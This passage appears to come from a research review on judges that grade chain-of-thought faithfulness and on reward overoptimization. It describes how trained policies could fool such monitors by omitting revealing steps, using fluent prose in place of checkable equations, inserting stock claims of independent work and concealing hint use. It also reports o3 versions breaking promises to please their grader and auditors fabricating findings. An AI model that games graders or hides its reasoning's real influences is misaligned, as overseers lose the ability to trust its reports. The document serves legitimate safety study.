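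Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible when the model must reason about it at length. Their results come from harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, and the cause of the omissions is still unknown, but they weaken the reply considerably. A developer who trains on hard questions can be more confident that the reasoning matters to the answer, but a judge that reads the reasoning will not detect an influence that the reasoning omits.

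### Planted errors and missing steps

Even a perfect reader would face the limits described so far, and actual judges also make mistakes. Mittal and Arike (2026) measured these mistakes in *C²-Faith* by inserting errors at known places in good reasoning. They used 450 solutions to math problems in which human raters had marked every step as correct and useful. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps.

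Three language models then served as judges. In the first test, they received the solution up to the altered step and judged whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, they received the whole solution and had to find the bad step. Both tests also included unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Altered step flagged | Sound step flagged | Error reported in altered solution | Error reported in sound solution | Exact step found |
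|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but it also rejected almost three in ten sound ones. When given whole solutions, every judge reported errors in at least 40% of the flawless ones, which makes a detection rate of around 90% much less impressive.

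The judges had even more trouble detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1, not a human, set the reference scores after seeing the original solution and the list of deletions. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges gave average scores of 2.91 to 3.29, compared with a reference score of 2.17. Their ranking of the solutions correlated only weakly with the reference ranking, at 0.15 to 0.33.

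All three judges date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. But even a judge with a perfect score on this benchmark could not detect the influence of the patient's sex in the thyroid cases.

### What counts as admitting a hint?

Hint tests avoid this problem because the researcher knows what changed the answer. The judge only has to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, but the verdict still depends heavily on which judge is used.

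*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, a companion to Young's *Lie to Me*, applied two more classifiers to the same cases. The first searched for 38 phrase patterns, such as a mention of what the professor suggested, and found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases. The second added a panel of three language models to review the cases without a match, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The 69.7% in *Lie to Me* came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

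The two methods disagreed much more on some hints than these averages suggest. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the search and panel together accepted 97.3% of the traces and Claude accepted 53.9%. Of the 2,034 traces with this hint, the search and panel accepted 883 that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 2 that they rejected. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. For hints that revealed how a grader would mark the answer, the two acceptance rates were within three percentage points of each other.

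Much of the disagreement comes from traces in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, says it will analyse the chemistry carefully, and then reports that it also arrives at B. The first method counts the mention, while Claude counts it only if the reasoning treats the hint as a reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to faithfulness in this data set, because in every trace the model had changed its answer to match the hint. A claim to have reached B independently is therefore misleading, even if the trace begins by mentioning the professor's suggestion.

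The choice of classifier also changes how models rank. Across the 12 models, Claude's rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, with 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The choice of text matters too. Using keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the models' thinking text acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answer text that users see. Young had no human labels, so we can't tell from these data which classifier is most accurate.

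### Agreement with human annotators

Shen and colleagues used the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench to compare eleven detection methods by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a method finds most unfaithful traces without flagging many faithful ones. The best method overall was a language model that rated the whole trace. On traces from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored between 67.8 and 79.2 depending on the subject. A version that looked for faulty steps usually did worse, partly because a trace with faulty steps can still be faithful.

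The same judge reached an F1 of only 41.6 to 54.7 on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. Shen and colleagues infer that stronger models write more convincing rationalizations. This may be true, but F1 also tends to fall when fewer traces are unfaithful. On mathematics problems, random guessing scored 37.4 on Llama's traces and 13.6 on Gemini's, so some of the drop comes from Gemini's smaller share of unfaithful traces.

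*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced accuracy, which avoids this problem by averaging accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces. With Qwen3, a prompted judge scored between 0.444 and 0.673 on five data sets, where 0.5 is guessing. The paper's own detector, which uses the model's internal states, averaged 0.749. The comparison favours the detector, since it was trained on labelled examples and the judge was not. Still, a judge that is close to chance on some subjects is a poor source of reward.

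Angdembay and colleagues tested how much of a judge's apparent skill comes from noticing wrong answers. They ran GPT-4o-mini with a single fixed prompt as a judge on the labelled traces in FaithCoT-Bench. In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer, although the share is nearer half in the counts published by Shen and colleagues. Predicting unfaithfulness solely from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.703. GPT-4o-mini, which did not see the correct answers, did somewhat better at 0.782. It reached 0.830 on traces with correct answers but only 0.679 on those with wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning was.

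Annotators probably knew whether an answer was correct when they labelled its reasoning. This may have affected their labels, and may partly explain the split between right and wrong answers. It does not explain why the judge was much worse at separating honest errors from dishonest ones, because all of those answers were wrong.

### When the intervention measures point the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues compared human labels of faithfulness with an intervention measure, which could serve as an alternative standard. The measure deletes each step in turn and treats a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Its AUROC against the human labels was 0.349, well below chance, so it tended to give higher scores to the traces that people had called unfaithful.

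They suggest that a model that really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is deleted, while a model that made up reasoning to fit a given answer may depend on every step. The same reversal occurred in their hint experiment, where the labels did not come from annotators. But the faithful traces in that experiment came from problems the model could already solve, so they would be robust to deletion anyway. The measure detects how strongly an answer depends on its reasoning. Whether that counts as faithfulness depends on the definition, and a policy trained to raise the measure could learn to write reasoning that annotators would reject.

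Model editing offers a way to test such measures without annotators. In 2022, Chan and colleagues defined the diagnosticity of a measure as the probability that it scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one:

D(*F*) = P( *F*(*u*) > *F*(*v*) | *u* is more faithful than *v* ).

They used random scores as the unfaithful explanations, which does not work for explanations in words. Zaman and Srivastava used pairs like the researcher and the lawyer instead, and called the result causal diagnosticity. They tested seven measures on two models with four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and combining several facts.

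No measure was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The measure that replaces the reasoning with filler scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen-2.5-7B but 0.280 with Gemma-2-9B. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, scoring above 0.5 in all eight settings, though significantly so in only five. On the task that combined several facts, no measure did significantly better than chance. Some measures scored close to 0, but these return only "faithful" or "unfaithful", so the two explanations often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure.

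These results also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava mostly edited a model by adding the false fact to its prompt. To check the edits, they tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. This happened less than half the time on the analogy task, so the labels there are doubtful. The fact-checking edits passed almost every time, so the large difference between Qwen and Gemma on that task is harder to dismiss.

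### Clean test data can be misleading

Human labels are scarce, so researchers often generate unfaithful reasoning deliberately. The most direct way is to give a model the correct answer and tell it to write a justification. Angdembay and colleagues did this with seven models, and probes trained on the models' activations distinguished the justifications from genuine solutions in all seven.

Llama probes trained on the most easily controlled traces transferred poorly to the human-labelled traces in FaithCoT-Bench. Their average AUROC was 0.431 on wrong answers and 0.557, not significantly above chance, on correct ones. Llama probes trained on the messier traces from the hint experiment did better on wrong answers, at 0.616, but Qwen probes from the same experiment did not transfer.

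This finding concerns probes, and a judge that reads text might behave differently. But the text classifier gives little reason for optimism, since it scored 0.476 on the human-labelled wrong answers after training on Llama's hint traces. A developer who validates a judge only on justifications that a model was instructed to write could easily end up with one that detects the effects of the instruction and misses unfaithfulness that arises without it.

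### Which errors could a policy exploit?

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a judge will perform as a reward. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the ability to recognize which questions tend to produce unfaithful reasoning doesn't help there. That ability may contribute substantially to the AUROC of 0.782 across all questions. If every response in a group is wrong, the figure of 0.679 is more relevant, and it means the judge scores the unfaithful trace higher in about a third of pairs.

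Random errors of this kind mostly slow training, because they cancel out over many responses. Errors that always favour the same kind of text, such as the generous scores for incomplete solutions in C²-Faith, do not cancel. If a judge is poor at detecting missing steps, a policy loses little reward by leaving out the ones that would reveal how it reached its answer, and it loses none by omitting an influence that the judge has no evidence of.

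Judges may also give undeserved credit for fluent wording. When o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, the step usually contained fewer mathematical symbols, and words such as "let" and "substitute" were more common. In its comments, o4-mini tended to affirm that the step followed without checking it. A policy could therefore improve its score by replacing equations with fluent descriptions of its work, which are harder to check.

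Hint tests can be gamed in a different way. Under a phrase search, a policy can earn full credit by mentioning the professor and then giving a derivation that it claims is independent. A stricter judge prevents this, but the policy could then learn to say that it relied on the hint whenever one appears. Young's test would not penalize this, because it includes only cases where the hint changed the answer. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their score, which a model could maximize by describing every fact in the patient's record as influential.

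## What do results on overoptimized reward models predict?

Training rewards a policy for exploiting a judge's consistent errors, but the damage depends on what the errors are and how strongly training optimizes for the judge's score. Researchers have measured this damage most precisely for reward models that score how much people would like a response. Those models do not score faithfulness, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a faithfulness judge would behave.

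### A model in place of human raters

Researchers need a trusted score for comparison to see when a rising score stops meaning better responses. Human ratings are too expensive to collect in the numbers required, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. That model's rating is the gold score, which is defined as what the developer really wants.

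The gold model compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized only the proxy score, which came from a small model, and recorded the gold score of the resulting responses.

They optimized against the reward model with best-of-N sampling, using N as high as 60,000, and with reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from the original by the KL divergence. This is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of a response under the new and original policies. It is measured in nats and is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-N they used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.84 nats for N = 16.

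The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Training past that turning point is called overoptimization.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Gold scores on individual questions are often this erratic, and they rise and fall smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

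### The fitted curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the original policy's gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the average gold score:

best-of-N: gold = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold = *d*(*a* − *b*·log *d*)

The coefficient *a* determines the early gain, and *b* determines how quickly further optimization reduces it. The researchers found these forms by trial and error. They chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is unreliable close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

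The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), with a gold score of *a*²/(4*b*), and returns to zero at twice that distance. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, for example, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which a developer reaches with N of about 1,400. Halving *b* doubles both the peak's height and the *d* at which it occurs. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), with a gold score of *b*·*d*.

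Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the policy could move further before the gold score began to fall. As the number of parameters grew, *b* fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically. For best-of-N, *a* also changed smoothly with proxy size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of *a* fitted every size.

More training data also helped, but the trend was less regular. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many different comparisons made a large difference, but repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect.

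Two of the findings could help a developer judge the risk in advance. Proxies that did equally well on held-out comparisons tended to be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data, though Gao and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. If the pattern held for faithfulness judges, ordinary validation would partly predict how well they survive optimization. Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy gained less from optimization against the proxy, but it didn't exploit the proxy any faster.

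KL divergence is not comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-N did for the same change in scores, because some of its movement was unrelated to the reward. A developer who knows that best-of-N is safe up to 6 nats therefore can't apply that limit to reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike in plots of the gold score against the proxy score.

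### What later work added

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization also occurs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which in its basic form does not let the policy probe a reward model with new outputs. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. They varied how strongly the training held each model to its starting point, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the data set.

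As the KL divergence grew, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary more often at first and then less often. Under the loosest settings, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no deterioration under one of the three methods. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the data support a rise and then a fall but don't determine the curve's exact shape.

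This matters for faithfulness experiments that use DPO, such as those of Ferreira and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues. Freezing the scores before training does not remove the risk. Rafailov and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on validation accuracy. A model trained with DPO implies a reward. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of this reward in ranking the labelled pairs was not clearly related to the quality of the summaries. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence of a relation, although they studied separate reward models.

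In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of training data limits the gain. Let *M* be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, *K* the KL divergence the developer allows, and σ the standard deviation of the gold score. In their model, the gold score can rise by at most

σ √( 2 · min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } ),

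where *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Two separate limits produce this formula. First, if the gold scores are normally distributed and the initial policy contains no information about them, moving the policy by *K* can raise its average gold score by at most σ√(2*K*). The second limit comes from the data, because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses and give no information about any others. The best possible outcome is the highest-scoring relevant response among those 2*M*, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

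More data therefore helps very little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) from 2.53 to 3.55, a gain of 40% for 500 times the labels. The formula also implies that *K* should grow only about as fast as log *M*, since allowing more movement than the data can support adds risk and no benefit.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy. The square-root-logarithmic form explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, far more than growth proportional to *M* or √*M* did. A plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

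The theorem puts an upper bound on the gain, which would explain why the gold score levels off but not why it falls. To explain the fall, we need to look at the proxy's errors.

### Why noise alone does not reverse the gain

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a trace's faithfulness and its plausibility, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. All quantities are measured in standard deviations of faithfulness. A developer samples 16 traces and keeps the one with the highest score.

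The best of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge would raise faithfulness by 1.77. If plausibility varies as much as faithfulness, the two share the gain in the score equally, and each rises by about 1.25. If plausibility has three times the spread, it has nine times the variance and takes nine tenths of the gain. Faithfulness then rises by only 0.56, while plausibility rises by about 5.0. In general, if σ_F and σ_P are the two standard deviations and *m* is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, faithfulness rises by

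*m* · σ_F² / √(σ_F² + σ_P²).

This increases with N however noisy the judge is. Gao and colleagues prove a matching result. If the gold score and the noise are normal and independent, the gold score rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy score, equal to the gold score's share of the total variance. Noise of this kind makes the judge's score too optimistic, but it can't make further optimization lower the gold score. The gold scores in their experiments did fall, so their proxies must have had some other flaw.

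The table extends the example to other kinds of error. Each entry gives the average faithfulness of the selected trace relative to that of an unselected one.

| How the judge errs | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility varies as much as faithfulness | +1.25 | +1.77 | +2.29 |
| Plausibility varies three times as much | +0.56 | +0.79 | +1.03 |
| The same, but plausible traces tend to be unfaithful (correlation −0.5) | −0.33 | −0.47 | −0.61 |
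| As in the first row, but a phrase found in 1 trace in 1,000 adds 20 points | +1.23 | +1.61 | +0.97 |
| The same, and traces with the phrase are 2 points less faithful | +1.20 | +1.42 | −0.30 |

In the third row, faithfulness and plausibility conflict. Admitting that a professor's opinion decided the answer is faithful but unconvincing, so a judge that rewards convincing reasoning could produce this pattern. Faithfulness then falls from the first step. A developer could detect this before training, because the judge's score would already correlate negatively with faithfulness, at about −0.19.

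The fourth row has the hump. The error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but still common enough to appear in large batches. At N = 16 the phrase almost never turns up, and selection works as it should. At N = 1,000 it turns up in most batches, and the trace that contains it is selected regardless of how faithful it is. Validation could easily miss this, since a random set of 500 traces has a 61% chance of not containing the phrase.

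Even so, the average in the fourth row stays above zero. The winning trace scores at least as high as the most plausible trace in the batch and can't be more plausible, so it must be at least as faithful. If plausibility and faithfulness are independent, the most plausible trace is, on average, as faithful as any other. Independent errors can therefore eliminate the gain from best-of-N, but they can't make the selected traces less faithful on average than the original ones. Selection can lower faithfulness only if what the judge overrates is linked to unfaithfulness, as in the last row, where the phrase might be a stock claim to have worked everything out independently.

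Reinforcement learning makes such a phrase more dangerous because it can make the phrase more frequent. If one response in a GRPO group of eight contains the phrase and the other seven score about the same as each other, that response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the rest get about −0.4. The updated policy uses the phrase more often, so it appears in more groups, and a phrase that first appeared by chance can become common.

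### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using the four kinds of Goodhart failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Each kind has a counterpart in a faithfulness judge.

The noise in the first two rows of the table causes regressional failure. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so the real gain is smaller than the gain in score. Gao and colleagues see this in the early part of their curves, where the gold score already climbs more slowly than the proxy score.

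Causal failure happens when a feature correlates with the desired quality but does not cause it. Traces with many intermediate steps may tend to be more faithful because a model that works through a problem writes more steps. A judge could learn to reward the number of steps, but adding steps to a rationalization would not make it faithful. This failure would look much like noise in the curves.

Extremal failure occurs when the policy writes text unlike anything in the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that was trained only on data in which longer answers are better, and that keeps rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. They think this kind of failure is mainly responsible for the coefficient *b*, and so for the downturn. It would also explain why larger proxies, which should generalize better, have a smaller *b*.

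If a developer retrains the proxy on fresh labels *k* times during optimization, and each round covers an equal part of the distance *d*, the reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gain of *b*·*d*·log *k*. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, which nobody had tested. On this account, retraining counters the extremal failure reflected in *b* but doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise reflected in *a*.

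In adversarial failure, the policy manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger policies.

In a more recent experiment where a language model did the scoring, Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. The first two rewards they tried scored each investigation separately, and under both the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations held up better. Misreporting what an investigation established resembles the failure one would fear from a faithfulness judge, although these rewards measured the quality of audits.

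### Less faithful, or only harder to rank?

A policy's faithfulness and its judge's accuracy can change independently, and selection alone can make a judge look worse even when it is working as intended.

In the first row of the table, score and faithfulness correlate at 0.71 among all the traces a policy writes, but at only about 0.48 among the winners of many best-of-16 rounds. The correlation falls, even with the same judge and policy, because the winners all have high scores. Their scores vary only about half as much as those of all traces, while the part of faithfulness that the score does not capture varies as much as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. It also explains why an admissions test can predict grades poorly among students who were admitted on the strength of that test. The selected traces are still 1.25 standard deviations more faithful than the rest.

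The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose training teaches a policy to begin every trace with a confident opening that adds ten points of plausibility and removes one point of faithfulness. The policy's scores rise by nine points although it has become less faithful. The judge still ranks the new traces as well as it ranked the old ones, with a correlation of 0.71, because the opening shifted them all equally.

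Gao and colleagues' curves show averages over all of a policy's outputs, so they would reveal the second problem but not the first. After the peak, a policy with a higher average proxy score has a lower average gold score, so the proxy can no longer be used to compare policies. It might still rank the final policy's outputs correctly, which is all that survival in the minimum sense requires, but the curves don't show whether it does.

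A low correlation after training is equally ambiguous, since it could reflect range restriction or new errors that the policy has learned to cause. A researcher can distinguish the two by checking whether traces with a given score are as faithful as traces with that score were before training. Selection by the score leaves this relation unchanged, as in the first row. If traces that score 2.5 averaged 1.25 for faithfulness before training and average 0.4 afterward, selection by the score cannot explain the drop.

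### When a policy aims at its grader

The four kinds of failure do not explain how a policy comes to exploit a judge. In the simplest case, training makes high-scoring habits more common without the policy representing anything about the judge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

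*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. The equation divides the change in a trait's average into selection, where outputs with the trait become more or less frequent depending on how the trait covaries with reward, and transmission, where the trait changes within the outputs themselves. The experiment trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO and tracked three features of its internal activations, keeping each output's trait score fixed so that only selection could act. The direction of a feature's change matched its initial correlation with reward, but the size and course of the change varied.

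The same logic applies to the Gaussian example, where faithfulness rises or falls according to its covariance with the score. A developer could estimate that covariance before training. Leaving out transmission would be a mistake for faithfulness, however, because the computation behind a trace can change while its text stays the same. A derivation that was once faithful can then become a rationalization, and measuring which texts became more frequent would not detect the change.

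A policy could also learn to represent the grader and write what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking policy behaves like one that pursues the intended goal.

They solved this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores its grader, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task should not make it more likely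 to break the promise.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke the promise in 40% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Later versions also sided with the grader more often across 14 coding evaluations with harmless choices of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Training that taught gpt-oss-120b, a different model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

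These results are strong evidence that the late o3 version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, but how common the effect is remains unclear. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training differed from o3's in many ways. The effect may depend partly on how varied the training is. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because looking for what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, unlike a habit suited to one task.

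Reward-seeking would be a particular problem for a faithfulness judge. What the judge rewards would influence what the policy writes, and faithful reasoning would have to disclose that influence. A judge that rewards reasoning for appearing to come only from the problem would penalize the disclosure. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but reasoned about the grader in only 30% to 32%, so they took some of these actions without mentioning the grader.

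A held-out measure may not help much either. Højmark and colleagues, who also count monitors and evaluation graders as graders, found models that recognized a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought would pass. Such a model could write candidly when it suspects a hint test and rationalize otherwise. This is still an inference from how models treat other graders, since the o3 experiments did not reward or measure faithful reasoning.

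### Faithfulness has no gold score

Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had defined the gold score themselves. Nobody can plot the same curve for faithfulness, because it has no accepted gold score. A developer would see the judge's score rise but would have no direct sign of when faithfulness began to fall.

If an existing measure of faithfulness is used as the gold score, the point at which that score peaks during optimization depends on the measure chosen. Angdembay and colleagues found that a measure based on deleting steps tended to rank traces in the opposite order to human annotators. If a developer optimized a model against a judge, one of these two scores could still be rising after the other had begun to fall.

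Faithfulness also differs from the gold model's score because it depends on information missing from the text. The gold model used only the prompt and response, which the proxies also received, so a large enough proxy with enough data could in principle have matched it. Making a text-only judge larger might reduce its extremal errors, and therefore *b*, but would not supply the missing information.

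More labels might not help, even at the slow rate that Aouad and colleagues derive. They assume that the comparisons reflect the gold score, apart from random noise. If annotators favour plausible reasoning, a judge trained on more of their labels gets better at measuring plausibility. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, that human raters may choose responses that only appear to match what the raters want, but their experiment leaves out this source of error. Many faithfulness judges are prompted language models with no training comparisons, so *M* has no clear value for them.

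These curves therefore can't be used to predict how many nats of training a faithfulness judge can withstand. The direction of some effects should generalize better. Light optimization is likely to help if the score correlates positively with faithfulness among responses to the same question. Stronger optimization makes rare, large scoring errors more likely to determine the outcome. Whether a faithfulness judge makes such errors depends on which features of an explanation people and models find convincing, and on whether unfaithful explanations have more of those features.

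## Do explanations stay faithful when they are rewarded for looking good?

Ordinary reward models score how much people would like a response, not how faithful it is, so they provide a first test. Ferreira and colleagues checked whether optimizing such a score leads to more concealment, using two tasks where they could identify what had influenced the answer.

### A forbidden solution and a forbidden stereotype

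In the first task, Math Book, a model has to solve a multiple-choice algebra problem. Its prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, and an instruction not to use the solutions. One of the two solved problems is the one the model has to solve. In the other task, BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about people such as a client and a toolmaker. Its prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

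Ferreira and colleagues then asked again without the forbidden cue, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". A drop in accuracy or in stereotypical answers shows how much the model had relied on the cue. A larger language model read the reasoning and judged whether it stated that the cue had been used. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 95% of the time in Math Book but only 79% in BiasQA, where it often judged that the reasoning stated this when it did not.

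The main policy, Llama-3.1-8B, did not follow the instructions before optimization. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, it solved 74.8% of the problems when the prompt included the solution and 56.7% when it didn't. It reported using the solution in only 1.6% of its responses.

The rewards came from two publicly available reward models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both score a response using only the prompt and the response's text, so neither could detect whether the answer depended on the cue.

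### What selection and training changed

With best-of-16 sampling and the larger reward model, Math Book accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Most of the extra accuracy did not come from the solutions, since the same selection raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6% when the solution was missing. The accuracy added by having the solution therefore fell from 18.8 points to 15.0. The fall in admissions is only two or three of the 254 test problems.

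BiasQA gives clearer evidence of harm. Stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% when the sentence included the profession, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it didn't. The profession's effect grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, while admissions rose only 7 points, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Ferreira and colleagues also counted individual unfaithful explanations. An explanation counts as unfaithful if it leads to the correct or stereotypical answer, it does not mention using the cue, and the model answers differently when the cue is removed. This count rose steadily with N in both tasks. But for best-of-N, they compared the selected response with a random response to the prompt without the cue. Selection by itself makes answers more accurate, so on at least 22% of the Math Book problems, a selected answer would be right and a random one wrong even if the cue had no influence. The count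 therefore overstates the harm in Math Book. It is more reliable in BiasQA, where selection without the cue had little effect.

Training with DPO avoids this problem because the comparison answer comes from the trained policy under the same decoding. After training with the larger reward model, unfaithful explanations in BiasQA rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with greedy decoding and from 14.1% to 25.0% with a majority vote over 16 samples. In Math Book, the increase was small with greedy decoding, from 24.8% to 27.2%, and larger with the majority vote, from 27.2% to 33.9%.

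The effect depended on both the reward model and the policy. The smaller reward model had a similar effect in Math Book but did not increase unfaithful explanations in BiasQA, and under majority-of-16 decoding it reduced them there from 14.1% to 9.8%. For Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller policy, DPO with either reward model nearly doubled the share of unfaithful Math Book explanations under majority decoding, from 21.1% to 39.9%. So rewarding quality often makes explanations less faithful, but the size of the effect varies a good deal between tasks and models.

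### A blind judge and a judge that punishes admissions

Such a reward can produce concealment in two ways. If the judge has no access to what produced the answer, it gives the same score to a response that admits using the cue and one that hides it, as long as both look equally good otherwise. Alternatively, the judge may score a response lower because it discloses the cue.

A small invented example shows how differently the two work. Suppose that training maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. The best policy then gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

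π₀(*y*) · exp( *r*(*y*) / β ),

where π₀ is the original probability and *r* the reward. DPO relies on the same result. Let β be 0.1, and suppose that 20% of responses use the cue before training and that 30% of those admit it. Using the cue leads to better answers, which add 0.1 to the reward.

| | Cue not used | Used and admitted | Used and concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 6% | 14% |
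| Blind judge | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Judge that also deducts 0.1 for an admission | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| Judge that deducts 0.1 for any use of the cue | 80% | 6% | 14% |

The blind judge doubles the share of concealed use even though it doesn't favor concealment. It rewards good answers, the cue produces good answers, and most responses that use the cue already didn't mention it. Punishing admissions adds only three points of concealed use here, but it cuts the share of cue users who admit it from 30% to 14%. The last column therefore understates the harm the punishing judge does to a reader who relies on occasional admissions to learn about the cue.

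Real reward models can give lower scores to responses that admit to breaking a rule. Ferreira and colleagues had a larger model write three responses to each of 200 Math Book prompts, which included an instruction not to use the solutions. One response was wrong, one was correct and admitted using the solutions, and one was correct without an admission. The larger reward model scored correct responses lower when they included the admission. When the researchers deleted the instruction, correct responses scored highly with or without it. The reward model was therefore penalizing disobedience, which is reasonable, but it could detect disobedience only when the response admitted it.

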